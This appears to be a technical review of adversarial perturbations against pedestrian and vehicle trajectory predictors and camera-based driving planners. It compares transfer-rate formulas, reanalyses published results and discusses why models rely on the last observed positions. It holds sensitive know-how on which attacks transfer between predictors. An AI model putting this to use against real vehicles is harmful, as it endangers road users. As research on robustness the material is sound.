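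Direct attacks raised the ADE of all four versions by similar amounts, between 1.3 and 1.6 m. The researchers calculated transfer rates separately for ADE, FDE, the miss rate and the off-road rate (the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area). The rates were at least 77 per cent between the two versions of the same network. They write that perturbations also transfer between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, but they give no minimum rate in the text, and these rates are presumably lower.

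They conclude that attacks on unseen models are feasible in the real world. The 77 per cent figure supports only a narrower claim, because the two versions share the same basic design and training recordings and differ only in whether they use a map. An attacker would have to know which network the target uses and train a similar one.

### What each score divides by what

Write E(T, δₛ) for the error of the target T on histories altered to defeat the source S, and E(T, 0) for its error on unaltered histories. The score used by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues divides the target's total error by the source's, then averages over the six measures:

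score = average over six measures of E(T, δₛ) / E(S, δₛ)

The transfer rate used by Cao and colleagues divides the increases in error instead:

rate = [ E(T, δₛ) − E(T, 0) ] / [ E(S, δₛ) − E(S, 0) ]

Their appendix refers to the percentage of increased error, so they may have expressed each increase as a share of the model's normal error rather than in metres. This would matter little for ADE, since their four models have similar normal errors, but more for the off-road rate, which ranges from 4.7 to 9.6 per cent before any attack.

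Suppose a source model has an error of 1 m on an unaltered history and 4 m on the altered one. A second model has an error of 2 m on both, so the perturbation doesn't change its error. The first formula, applied to this one measure, still gives 2 / 4 = 50 per cent, while the second gives 0 / 3 = 0 per cent. If the altered history raised the second model's error to 3 m, the scores would be 75 and 33 per cent. Scores from the two formulas therefore can't be compared with each other. They also can't be compared with the collision rates from the pedestrian test, because neither formula counts collisions.

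Dividing by the source's error also means that, under both formulas, equally complete transfer can score differently in each direction. In the nuScenes experiment, a direct attack raised the FDE by 4.46 m for Trajectron++ and 1.94 m for AgentFormer, both with a map. If a perturbation made on Trajectron++ harmed AgentFormer as much as a direct attack does, the transfer rate would be 1.94 / 4.46 = 43 per cent. If a perturbation made on AgentFormer harmed Trajectron++ as much as a direct attack does, the rate would be 4.46 / 1.94 = 230 per cent.

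A more useful comparison keeps the target fixed and asks how much of the damage done by a direct attack a transferred perturbation achieves:

share = [ E(T, δₛ) − E(T, 0) ] / [ E(T, δₜ) − E(T, 0) ]

Here δₜ is a perturbation made on the target itself. The share is 0 if the transferred perturbation has no effect and 100 per cent if it does as much damage as a direct attack. For the pedestrian predictors, the share averages about three quarters when calculated from collision rates instead of errors.

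Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues don't report this share, but their average errors allow a rough estimate. For each pair, we can use these errors in the first formula to calculate the score if the target were unaffected and the score if it did as badly as under a direct attack. The estimated share is the gap between the unaffected score and the reported score, divided by the gap between the two calculated scores.

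| Source → target | Reported score (%) | Score with no effect (%) | Score with full effect (%) | Estimated share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ → FQA | 64.7 | 11 | 67 | 96 |
| GRIP++ → FQA | 60.8 | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| Trajectron++ → GRIP++ | 39.5 | 10 | 90 | 37 |
| FQA → GRIP++ | 42.8 | 12 | 133 | 25 |
| GRIP++ → Trajectron++ | 15.5 | 7 | 117 | 8 |
| FQA → Trajectron++ | 16.5 | 8 | 155 | 6 |

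The estimated scores for perturbations with no effect are lower than the 50 per cent in the invented example because the four directional measures average close to zero on unaltered histories. These estimates could be quite inaccurate because they assume that the researchers divided one average error by another rather than averaging the ratios from each scene.

Even so, the targets differ much more than the reported scores suggest. Perturbations made on Trajectron++ do almost as much damage to FQA as perturbations made on FQA itself. Those made on FQA do little damage to Trajectron++, although they usually raise its error slightly. The pedestrian matrix had a milder form of the same asymmetry. An attacker could therefore defeat both predictors after practising only on Trajectron++, but would learn little about defeating it from practising on FQA.

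### The STEP experiment

Schumann and colleagues tested four newer models: ADAPT, FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer. Wayformer predicts one road user at a time, while the others predict everyone in the scene together. They trained each model in three ways: on Argoverse 2, a large dataset recorded mostly in the United States; on rounD, a smaller dataset from German roundabouts; and on Argoverse 2 followed by brief further training (fine-tuning) on rounD. They tested all twelve versions on rounD.

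Like AdvDO, the attack alters the control actions behind a car's path. The researchers limited how far the path could move to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, and computed the perturbations on the model versions trained only on rounD. They could not attack FJMP directly because part of its data processing runs in software that doesn't provide gradients, so they used it only as a target for perturbations computed on the other models.

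The table below gives their results as ADE in metres, scored on the best of six forecasts. Each group lists the figures for the limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. Direct attacks are in bold.

| Target | Trained on | Unaltered | Made on ADAPT | Made on AutoBot | Made on Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Argoverse 2 | 3.06 | 3.24 / 3.40 / 3.61 | 3.14 / 3.15 / 3.19 | 3.14 / 3.18 / 3.23 |
| ADAPT | both | 1.82 | 1.92 / 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.82 / 1.82 / 1.89 | 1.83 / 1.83 / 1.88 |
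| ADAPT | rounD | 1.74 | **1.82 / 1.99 / 2.32** | 1.62 / 1.73 / 1.79 | 1.66 / 1.73 / 1.83 |
| FJMP | Argoverse 2 | 5.81 | 6.59 / 6.73 / 6.88 | 6.54 / 6.54 / 6.54 | 6.53 / 6.52 / 6.54 |
| FJMP | both | 2.61 | 12.08 / 12.05 / 12.03 | 12.05 / 12.08 / 12.06 | 12.04 / 12.07 / 12.05 |
| FJMP | rounD | 2.02 | 12.60 / 12.58 / 12.52 | 12.62 / 12.62 / 12.57 | 12.64 / 12.65 / 12.66 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 5.00 | 9.32 / 9.38 / 9.45 | 9.26 / 9.26 / 9.30 | 9.27 / 9.28 / 9.30 |
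| AutoBot | both | 1.88 | 12.28 / 12.29 / 12.29 | 12.27 / 12.27 / 12.28 | 12.27 / 12.27 / 12.28 |
| AutoBot | rounD | 1.65 | 14.48 / 14.48 / 14.49 | **14.48 / 14.47 / 14.49** | 14.48 / 14.48 / 14.49 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.21 | 8.27 / 8.43 / 8.53 | 8.23 / 8.23 / 8.26 | 8.25 / 8.29 / 8.33 |
| Wayformer | both | 1.27 | 9.36 / 9.46 / 9.61 | 9.33 / 9.33 / 9.40 | 9.35 / 9.50 / 9.64 |
| Wayformer | rounD | 1.36 | 10.21 / 10.24 / 10.31 | 10.19 / 10.17 / 10.16 | **10.18 / 10.16 / 10.23** |

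Apart from ADAPT, every model trained or fine-tuned on rounD has several times its normal error on the altered data, whichever model the perturbations came from. Schumann and colleagues see this as a potential vulnerability, because an attacker without the exact model in a vehicle may be able to use another model trained on similar data.

The figures are too uniform for this to be the most likely explanation. AutoBot trained on rounD has an error between 14.47 and 14.49 m in all nine conditions. Perturbations made on AutoBot itself harm it no more than those made on ADAPT or Wayformer, and perturbations limited to 1 m harm it no more than those limited to 0.25 m. Normally, an attack does more damage when it can use the target's own gradients or make larger changes. Wayformer's highest error also doesn't come from its own perturbations.

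Something that all the altered histories have in common probably causes most of the damage. For example, the attack smooths the paths to keep their curvature and acceleration reasonable, and some models may handle smoothed paths badly. Another possibility is that the models are so fragile that even a 0.25 m perturbation pushes their error to a ceiling. Putting the paths through the same processing with no perturbation added would show which explanation is right, but the table has no column for this.

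### Why ADAPT behaves differently

Only ADAPT responds as expected. Its error grows with the limit, and for the version trained on rounD it is highest under ADAPT's own perturbations. At the 1 m limit, these add 0.58 m to its error, compared with 0.06 m for perturbations made on AutoBot and 0.09 m for those made on Wayformer. By the target-based measure, AutoBot's perturbations do 10 per cent of the damage of a direct attack and Wayformer's do 16 per cent. At the 0.25 m limit, transferred perturbations make ADAPT more accurate.

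Schumann and colleagues attribute this improvement to the smoothing, which may help ADAPT more than the small perturbations harm it. They also suggest that ADAPT's architecture is inherently more robust, since it handled the move from Argoverse 2 to rounD best. If smoothing can help ADAPT, it could also harm the other models, but the researchers do not discuss this.

The ADAPT results also separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, which the pedestrian test could not do. At the 1 m limit, perturbations made on the version trained only on rounD added 0.58 m to that version's error and 0.55 m to the error of the version trained only on Argoverse 2, which has the same architecture but shares none of the training recordings. Perturbations made on AutoBot and Wayformer barely affected the rounD version of ADAPT, although all three were trained on the same roundabouts. For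 ADAPT, then, sharing an architecture matters much more for transfer than sharing training data. This is only one model, trained once on each dataset, but the result agrees with the high transfer rates that Cao and colleagues found between versions of the same network.

The researchers suggest that a large, varied training set also protects a model, because the versions of FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer trained only on Argoverse 2 deteriorated least. FJMP's error rose from 5.81 m to about 6.5 m, while the version trained on rounD went from 2.02 m to more than 12 m. But the Argoverse 2 versions started with the highest errors, so they had less accuracy to lose. The fine-tuned versions had also learned from the large dataset, yet they deteriorated almost as badly as those trained on rounD alone.

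The other two transfer formulas give absurd results here. At the 1 m limit, perturbations made on ADAPT raise AutoBot's error by 12.85 m and ADAPT's own by 0.58 m, which is a transfer rate of about 2,200 per cent by the AdvDO formula. For perturbations made on AutoBot and tested on ADAPT, the rate is 0.5 per cent. Most of this difference comes from the large increase in AutoBot's error, which may have little to do with the attack.

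### Planners that work from camera images

Some driving systems have no separate trajectory predictor. They take camera images and output the car's own path, so an attacker alters pixels rather than positions. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between four such planners: DiffusionDrive and three from a single family, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense. All four score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score.

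The researchers computed a single pattern of faint pixel changes for each planner and added it to every frame from one camera. They then applied each pattern to the other three planners, which gave twelve pairs. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family but give no figures.

Transfer within the GTRS family was partial, as measured by a driving score that combines safety, progress and comfort and has a maximum of 1. The pattern made on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78, while a direct attack lowered it to 0.57, so the transferred pattern did about 30 per cent as much damage. The pattern made on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.87 to 0.81, about 9 per cent of the damage done by a direct attack, which lowered it to 0.09.

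The same results show that counting successful attacks can be misleading. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful in a scenario if the driving score falls at all. By this measure, the pattern made on GTRS-DP succeeded against GTRS-Aug in 100 per cent of scenarios, but it lowered the average score only from 0.84 to 0.80. The 90.25 per cent figure for vehicle predictors is the same kind of count.

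The researchers attribute the transfer results to what the planners share. The GTRS planners use the same network to extract image features, and they crop and resize images in the same way, to 512 × 2,048 pixels. DiffusionDrive uses a different network and images of 256 × 1,024 pixels. One resizing may largely average away an adversarial pattern that survives the other.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) provides some support for this. It reports that adversarial image patches made on one driving model worked on two versions of another about as well as when the attacker knew the target's parameters. The target model used the same type of image network as the first but a different network for choosing actions. However, *UniAda* (2026), first published in a journal in 2024, reports weak transfer between two related driving models, CILRS and CILR, for its own attack and two others. Attacks therefore do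 not always transfer between similar camera-based models.

### Do position inputs make transfer easier?

Trajectory predictors receive far fewer numbers than camera-based planners. A car's history in Apolloscape has six positions, or twelve numbers, while a GTRS planner receives an image with more than three million colour values. Limits on speed and acceleration also rule out many ways of changing the car's history.

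With so few numbers, perturbations made for different models are more likely to resemble each other by chance. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.29 for twelve dimensions and 0.001 for a million. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues make a related argument that attackers who can only query a predictor do almost as well as those who know its parameters because the space they have to search is small.

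Positions also have the same meaning for every predictor. If an attacker shifts a car's last observed position to the left, every model receives the shifted position, whereas two camera-based planners that resize images differently don't receive the same altered pixels. This could explain why transfer was so strong between recurrent pedestrian predictors but close to zero between camera-based planners from different families.

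The comparison has two weaknesses. The attacks on trajectory predictors tailor a perturbation to each scene, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues used one pattern for all frames in their transfer test. In their direct attacks, tailoring the pattern to each frame did more damage than using a single pattern to three of the four planners, so it might have improved transfer too. The planners also choose from a fixed list of paths, so their output stays the same if a transferred pattern changes the candidates' scores without changing which one comes first. A trajectory predictor outputs positions directly, so even a small effect changes its error.

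Taking few inputs is also not enough to make perturbations transfer between models. Trajectron++ received the same altered positions as FQA and GRIP++, but perturbations made on those two models did it little harm. ADAPT's error likewise stayed close to normal under perturbations made on AutoBot or Wayformer. Strong transfer seems to require that the models also respond similarly to the altered positions, and the vehicle results suggest that predictors with different architectures often do not.

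## Evidence that predictors depend on the last observed positions

If perturbations transfer because different models respond to the same part of a person's history, the last few observed positions are the obvious candidate. Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the predictors they attacked are "over-dependant" on the last one. The evidence comes from three kinds of test, which support different conclusions:

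- A sensitivity test changes one observed position and measures how far the forecast moves. It shows what a trained model reacts to, but a strong reaction may be the right one.
- A removal test withholds the older positions and measures the loss of accuracy. If there is no loss, the model was getting nothing useful from them, although another model might.
- An attack test looks at which positions a successful perturbation moves most. It shows where a model is easiest to exploit, but the other positions may be exploitable too.

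### How far each observed position moves the forecast

Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of less than 0.2 m to one observed position at a time. Noise on the last position affected the predictions most.

A constant-velocity model's forecast depends only on the last two positions, and slightly more on the last one. We would therefore expect a network that mostly extends the latest step to be most sensitive to the last position. Some of this sensitivity is also unavoidable, because any forecast that starts from the person's current position will move when that position moves.

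Schöller and colleagues measured the influence of each part of the history in two networks. The first, FF, is a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole history at once. The second, RED, reads the history with a recurrent network. Both receive the seven displacements between the eight observed positions, rather than the positions themselves. With the trained network held fixed, the researchers added up the absolute values of all the predicted displacements and computed the gradient of this total with respect to each observed displacement. They then summed the sizes of the gradients over the test set and converted them to shares:

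| Part of the history | Share of influence in FF (%) | Share of influence in RED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest displacement | 68.2 | 80.3 |
| The one before it | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| The five older ones together | 23.7 | 11.4 |

In the constant-velocity model, the latest displacement would have 100 per cent of the influence. In FF, the influence of the five oldest displacements fluctuated between 3.8 and 6 per cent instead of declining steadily with age. The researchers take this as a sign that the older displacements don't help to predict the future.

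The method can miss some effects because it reduces the whole forecast to one total. If an older displacement made the early predicted steps longer and the later ones shorter, the two changes could cancel out in that total. The method also assigns shares to displacements, whereas an attacker moves positions. Moving the second-to-last position changes the latest displacement by as much as moving the last one does, so an attacker can exploit a network's reliance on that displacement through either position.

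The same researchers found correlations between 0.91 and 1.0 among the displacements in a person's history. They argue that the older displacements are mostly redundant and act more like noise than signal. But these correlations come from many people walking in different directions, which makes them high even if individuals vary their pace. If half the people walked east and half walked west, covering 0.52 m per step on average, a correlation of 0.91 would still allow each person's steps to vary by about 0.16 m, almost a third of their length. Such variation might show that someone is slowing down, so the correlations alone can't establish that the older history is useless.

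### Forecasts from the last step alone

The constant-velocity model is a more direct test because it uses no older history. Schöller and colleagues compared it with neural predictors on the five ETH and UCY sets. Its average ADE was 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m for RED, the best of the single-forecast networks. Its FDE was also lower, at 0.83 m compared with 0.91 m.

Some networks produce 20 forecasts and are scored only on the best one. To compare the constant-velocity model with them, the researchers made 20 constant-velocity forecasts with randomly varied directions. This version had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social-GAN.

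Nearly all of the constant-velocity model's advantage over RED comes from one set, Hotel, where its ADE was 0.27 m and RED's was 0.47 m. On the other four sets, their averages were 0.42 and 0.43 m. Most people in Hotel walk up or down the image, while most in the other sets walk across it, and the networks had learned the usual direction of travel from their training data. After the researchers rotated the training paths at random, RED's ADE fell to 0.30 m on Hotel and 0.41 m on average. The remaining gap is too small to show that the constant-velocity model is better. More importantly, RED gained nothing measurable from the six older positions.

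Using more of the history can even make predictions worse. A constant-acceleration model, which extrapolates from the last three positions, had an ADE of 0.84 m, more than twice that of the constant-velocity model. People who are speeding up or turning rarely keep doing so for another 4.8 seconds.

The researchers then trained FF and RED on shorter and shorter histories, from seven displacements down to one:

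| Network | ADE with full history (m) | ADE with latest displacement only (m) |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| RED | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The results for the lengths in between were about the same. This is the cleanest of the removal tests, because each network was trained on the amount of history it received. It shows that these two networks did not need older positions on these recordings.

It is less certain that the older positions contain no useful information, since a larger or differently designed network might be able to use them. Unusual behaviour also has little effect on the average error. If older positions helped only with people who are about to stop or turn, and these made up one case in twenty, an improvement of 0.2 m in those cases would lower the average by only 0.01 m.

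### Withholding history from models already trained

Two later studies tested a wider range of pedestrian models, but without retraining them for shorter histories. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, gave five models one, two or eight observed time steps from the ETH and UCY recordings. A time step here includes velocity as well as position, so for models that use velocity or displacements, a single time step already contains the latest movement. The researchers mostly filled the missing entries with zeros. The table gives the ADE in metres for a single forecast:

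| Model | One time step | Two time steps | Eight time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.555 |
| Social-GAN | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.774 |
| Social-Implicit | 1.110 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| AgentFormer | 1.941 | 1.175 | 0.891 |
| Y-Net | 3.757 | 1.496 | 1.117 |

When given only the latest time step, Trajectron++ lost about 1 cm of accuracy and Social-GAN became slightly more accurate. Social-Implicit, a feed-forward model, needed two time steps but gained little from the other six. AgentFormer and Y-Net, which encodes the history as a heatmap over the scene, continued to improve as they received more time steps.

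None of the five beat the constant-velocity model, which had an ADE of 0.520 m. (This is higher than the 0.39 m in the earlier comparison, mainly because of a large difference on one of the five sets, so absolute errors from the two studies are not comparable.)

The results for Trajectron++ and Social-GAN are the most informative. Replacing a person's earlier displacements with zeros makes the person appear to stand still and then suddenly start moving. If the forecast is just as accurate after such a large change, the model must make very little use of the earlier displacements. Social-GAN was also one of the four models in the pedestrian transfer test, although Uhlemann et al. used a version that ignores neighbours.

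The rising errors of AgentFormer and Y-Net are harder to interpret. These models may have lost useful information, or they may have handled an unfamiliar kind of input badly. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the second effect can be in a later model, a small network for predicting pedestrian movement in traffic. The network was trained on ten observed positions, and its ADE rose to as much as 2.14 m when it was given fewer. After further training with positions randomly removed, its ADE was about 0.62 m with only two positions. Most of the original increase therefore came from the lack of suitable training rather than from the missing information.

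Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, tested four models under more realistic conditions. They took 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings from a car driving through central Tartu, in Estonia, and replayed them through the software of a self-driving car. The models received positions from the software's own detection and tracking, with all its errors. The table gives the average error in metres, recalculated whenever a new position arrived and scored on the best of five forecasts:

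| Model | Two positions | Four positions | Eight positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECNet | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| SGNet | 2.19 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| GATraj | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| MUSE-VAE | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

MUSE-VAE, which also uses a map, did not improve when given more than two observed positions. SGNet and GATraj made most of their gains by the fourth position, while PECNet kept improving up to the eighth. The standard deviation across repeated runs on one scene was 0.04 to 0.07 m, so GATraj's final gain of 0.03 m may be due to chance, but PECNet's gain of 0.19 m probably isn't.

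Even with eight observed positions and five attempts, PECNet was slightly less accurate than a single constant-velocity forecast, which had an error of 1.61 m. None of the networks beat the constant-velocity model when each had only one attempt. PECNet may be using the older positions to average out tracking errors, which would be useful even if older movements contained no information about where people intend to go.

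### Newer models and street traffic

Older history matters somewhat more in recordings of street traffic. *Snapshot* forecasts the movement of pedestrians in Argoverse 2 over 6 seconds, using positions 0.1 seconds apart. Increasing the history from two positions to ten, which span about one second, lowered the ADE from 0.617 to 0.567 m (8 per cent). Removing the map from the full model raised the error by 0.082 m, and removing all other road users raised it by 0.018 m. The history beyond the last two positions therefore reduced the error less than the map did, but more than the other road users did.

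One of the paper's examples suggests where the gain comes from. Given two observed positions, the network predicted that a pedestrian would cross the road. Given ten, it detected that the person's movement was changing and did not predict a crossing. Neither forecast matched the true path exactly, but the difference between them would matter for an approaching car.

History from more than a second ago may add little for pedestrians. Three leading general-purpose models, which use five seconds of history, had ADEs of 0.693 to 0.699 m on the same test as *Snapshot*. The comparison isn't conclusive, because *Snapshot*'s network was designed for pedestrians and trained to produce a single path.

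For road users in general, longer histories seem to matter more. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Recover to Predict* that DeMo, a recent transformer-based predictor, became significantly less accurate as they shortened its history. Training a separate model for each length brought only modest gains, so unfamiliar input cannot be the main problem, though it was for *Snapshot*'s network. Their Argoverse histories were all at least one second long and varied in steps of ten positions, so the results don't show how much of DeMo's accuracy comes from the last two positions.

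Their own method reconstructs the missing history in stages and makes forecasts from short histories much more accurate. It forecasts from only the short history and the map, so its gains must come from using these inputs better. Part of the accuracy that DeMo lost was therefore not due to a lack of information.

Other recent work on pedestrians also tries to reconstruct missing history. *Diffusion^2* (2025) infers a person's earlier path from two observed positions and accounts for the uncertainty of this estimate. *ObsBridge* (2026) tests forecasts on a dataset in which 85.4 per cent of pedestrian histories are incomplete. For people visible in only one to three frames, its method lowered the ADE from 0.69 to 0.64 m. These results show that a reconstructed history can help a network, but they don't measure how much the network relies on the last positions.

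Varying the history length can also change which people are in the test, since a longer history excludes anyone who has only just come into view. The STEP platform, by Schumann and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the same selection of scenes. It would be well suited to repeating the removal tests on current models, ideally with retraining and histories as short as two positions.

### Where attacks make their changes

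S-ATTack tends to make its largest shifts at the last time steps, which agrees with the noise test but is not independent evidence. The attack changes each position in proportion to a gradient, so it makes the largest changes where the model is most sensitive. An independent test would be to hold the last two positions fixed and count the collisions the attack could still cause by moving the others.

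S-ATTack succeeded less often against PECNet than against the four models in the transfer test. This weakly suggests that using more of the history might protect a model, but the difference in data noted earlier could also explain the result.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues state that the vehicle predictor FQA relies mainly on the last two positions. They consider this an advantage under attack, because changes to the other positions have little effect. The direct attacks on the Apolloscape recordings did raise FQA's error less than that of Trajectron++. Trajectron++ uses extra features that a change to any observed position can affect, so an attacker has more ways to alter its predictions.

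The researchers suggest that this explains the difference, but the two models differ in many ways, so there may be other causes. They also report that FQA makes large errors when a vehicle is following a curve, because it mostly continues in the direction of the last observed movement.

Cao and colleagues came closest to separating the current state of a vehicle from its older history. In the main version of their attack, AdvDO, the altered path must begin in the same state as the original but may end in a different one. In a second version, the car's current state is fixed, so the attacker can change only how the car got there. The table gives the ADE in metres and the share of the main attack's damage that remained in the second version:

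| Model | Unaltered | Current state fixed | Initial state fixed | Damage remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 26 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 | 21 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.48 | 3.20 | 45 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.49 | 3.58 | 26 |

The researchers conclude that the current state is important for prediction. The models also use older history, since an attacker who leaves the current state alone can still cause a fifth to nearly half of the damage, or 33 to 61 per cent when measured by FDE.

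The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the current state. In the main version, the altered path can end up to about 1 m from the car's recorded position, but the researchers still compare the forecast with the recorded future. A model that predicted the same manoeuvre from the new position could therefore appear to have an error of up to 1 m. For AgentFormer with a map, the total increase in ADE was 1.56 m, so this effect could be substantial. Fixing the current state also leaves the attacker with fewer possible paths, which would reduce the damage even if the model weighted every position equally.

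### Is the dependence a defect?

The results of Schöller and colleagues suggest that the models are not "over-dependant" on the last position, at least if the aim is accuracy on the ETH and UCY recordings. If older positions add almost no information to the latest step, a network that has learned to minimize its average error should rely on that step.

This makes accurate forecasts fragile, as a comparison of two simple predictors shows. The constant-velocity model extends the last step, while the other fits a straight line through all eight positions and extends that. An attacker who can shift each position sideways by up to 0.2 m can move the final constant-velocity forecast by 5 m, as calculated earlier, but the fitted line's forecast by only 1.2 m, because each position has much less influence on the line.

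Suppose a person takes five steps north, turns, and takes two steps east, each 0.5 m long. If the person keeps walking east, the constant-velocity forecast is exactly right. The fitted line still points mostly north, and after twelve more steps its forecast is about 7 m off. Because the constant-velocity model depends on the last observed positions, it responds quickly to a real turn but also strongly to a false one.

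How much weight to give the last step also depends on how accurately the positions are measured. If each coordinate had an independent random error of 5 cm, these errors alone would put the final constant-velocity forecast off by 1.1 m on average, but the fitted line would be off by only about 0.15 m for someone walking straight. In the tests by Schöller and colleagues, the constant-velocity model's total final error was only 0.83 m, so the recorded positions must have been more consistent from one step to the next than they would be with independent 5 cm errors.

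Positions from a moving car's sensors are less reliable than those in clean recordings. When Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues installed *Snapshot*'s network in an automated vehicle, noisy detections at first made its forecasts inconsistent. Adding a little noise to the training positions improved the forecasts significantly. The finding that older history carries little information therefore applies to clean recordings. When positions are noisy, older history helps estimate the current velocity, even if it reveals nothing about a person's intentions.

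Older positions could also help reveal a false last step. If someone has walked straight for nearly three seconds and then appears to turn by 16 degrees, the turn may be real or the last position may be wrong. A predictor that uses only the last step cannot account for the second possibility, whereas one that also uses earlier steps could respond more cautiously. Training on clean recordings does little to teach a network this, because the apparent turn in those recordings is nearly always real.

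## Why the same perturbation works on different models

If several predictors all extrapolate from the latest step, a perturbation that falsifies that step for one also falsifies it for the others. This would explain why perturbations transfer between pedestrian predictors, but so would several other similarities between the models. Research on image classifiers offers a general account of transfer, which requires only that two models respond similarly to small changes in the input, for whatever reason.

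### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the fact that a model's response to a very small change is roughly linear. If the attacker can spend a total shift of ε, the best use of it is to push the input along the source model's gradient. The target's failure measure then rises by

increase = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

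where g is the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a direct attack the angle is zero, so the increase is ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the direct damage that a transferred perturbation achieves. At 1 the perturbation transfers completely, at 0 it does nothing, and below 0 it makes the target's output better.

The size of the target's gradient determines how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the angle between the source's and target's gradients determines how useful that source is. Demontis and colleagues add that if the source's loss changes a lot when it is trained on a different sample of data, the search for a perturbation may settle on a weakness that only that trained model has.

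They tested this explanation on images of handwritten eights and nines, training the target models on 5,900 images and the source models on 5,900 others. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The cosine similarity between two models' gradients correlated with how much of the direct attack's effect transferred. Simpler, more strongly regularized sources produced perturbations that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source data. *TRS* (2021) and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) later proved theorems that derive a minimum rate of transfer from the similarity of the models' gradients and the smoothness of the models.

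No one appears to have published measurements of the angle between trajectory predictors' gradients, but the transfer matrix for pedestrian predictors allows an indirect check. The cosine of that angle is the same in both directions, so when two models' perturbations are swapped, each model should take the same share of its direct damage, meaning the damage done by its own perturbations. Social Attention and Social-GAN fit this well, with shares of 63 and 64 per cent. Social-LSTM and Social-GAN don't, because Social-GAN's perturbations do 94 per cent of the direct damage to Social-LSTM, while Social-LSTM's do only 38 per cent of the direct damage to Social-GAN.

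This could be because collisions are binary, perturbations differ in size, and real networks are not linear, all of which the formula leaves out. S-ATTack also stops at the first collision, and Demontis and colleagues note that perturbations that push the source model well past the point of failure tend to transfer better than those that barely reach it.

Non-linearity could also explain why Social-LSTM's perturbations did slightly better against D-Pool than a direct attack did, a result the formula rules out. Demontis and colleagues saw transferred attacks outperform direct ones when corrupting training data, and cite an earlier report of this for altered inputs. They attribute it to smoother source models, on which the search for an attack is less likely to get stuck. Social-LSTM's perturbations therefore need not have been unusually large to outperform the direct attack.

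Transfer also depends on the kind of limit placed on the perturbation. If each coordinate has its own limit, the best perturbation moves every coordinate that influences the source model's prediction by the full amount. A perturbation made on a source that responds to the whole history will therefore usually move the last two positions along with the others, which may be enough to mislead a target that uses only those two. A perturbation made on a model that uses only the last two positions leaves the older ones unchanged, so it may have little effect on a model that responds to the whole history. This could be why perturbations made on Trajectron++ did nearly full damage to FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, while those made on FQA did little to Trajectron++.

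### A worked example with simple predictors

Some invented cases along a single axis show how much the weighting of positions matters. Take nine observed positions, as in TrajNet++, and let the attacker move each one by at most e. The constant-velocity forecast k steps ahead is

(1 + k) · last position − k · second-to-last position

At the twelfth step the weights are 13 and −12. Moving the last position by e and the second-to-last by −e shifts the forecast by 25e, or 0.75 m if e is 0.03 m.

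Another predictor fits a straight line to all nine positions and extends it. Its forecast for the twelfth step weights the positions, from oldest to latest, by −0.96, −0.69, −0.42, −0.16, 0.11, 0.38, 0.64, 0.91 and 1.18. The best attack moves the four oldest positions by −e and the five latest by e, which shifts the forecast by 5.4e, or 0.16 m.

A third predictor takes 80 per cent of its velocity from the latest step and 20 per cent from the step before. Its weights on the last three positions are −2.4, −7.2 and 10.6, from older to newer. The table shows how far each perturbation moves each forecast:

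| Perturbation made for | Constant velocity | 80/20 mix | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 25e | 17.8e | 0.27e |
| 80/20 mix | 25e | 20.2e | −0.38e |
| Fitted line | e | e | 5.4e |

The constant-velocity model and the 80/20 mix share nearly all their weaknesses. Perturbations made for the mix do full damage to the constant-velocity model, and those made for the constant-velocity model do 88 per cent of the possible damage to the mix.

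Only 4 or 5 per cent of the damage transfers between the constant-velocity model and the fitted line. The perturbation made for the line moves the last two positions in the same direction, so it leaves the latest step unchanged. The cosine between these two models' gradients is 0.12, less than the 0.33 typical of two random directions in nine dimensions. The cosine for the constant-velocity model and the mix is 0.97.

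But the constant-velocity model and the fitted line make the same forecast for anyone who walks straight at a steady pace. So two predictors can make the same forecasts for most of the walks in a set of recordings and still have almost no weaknesses in common.

At the other extreme, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if two networks give the same output for every possible input, any change to the input harms both equally, however differently they work inside. Changes to a network's internal activations generally don't carry over to the other network. Real predictors lie between the two extremes. Similar accuracy on recorded walks doesn't show where, because the models may still respond differently to altered walks.

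### Brittle features

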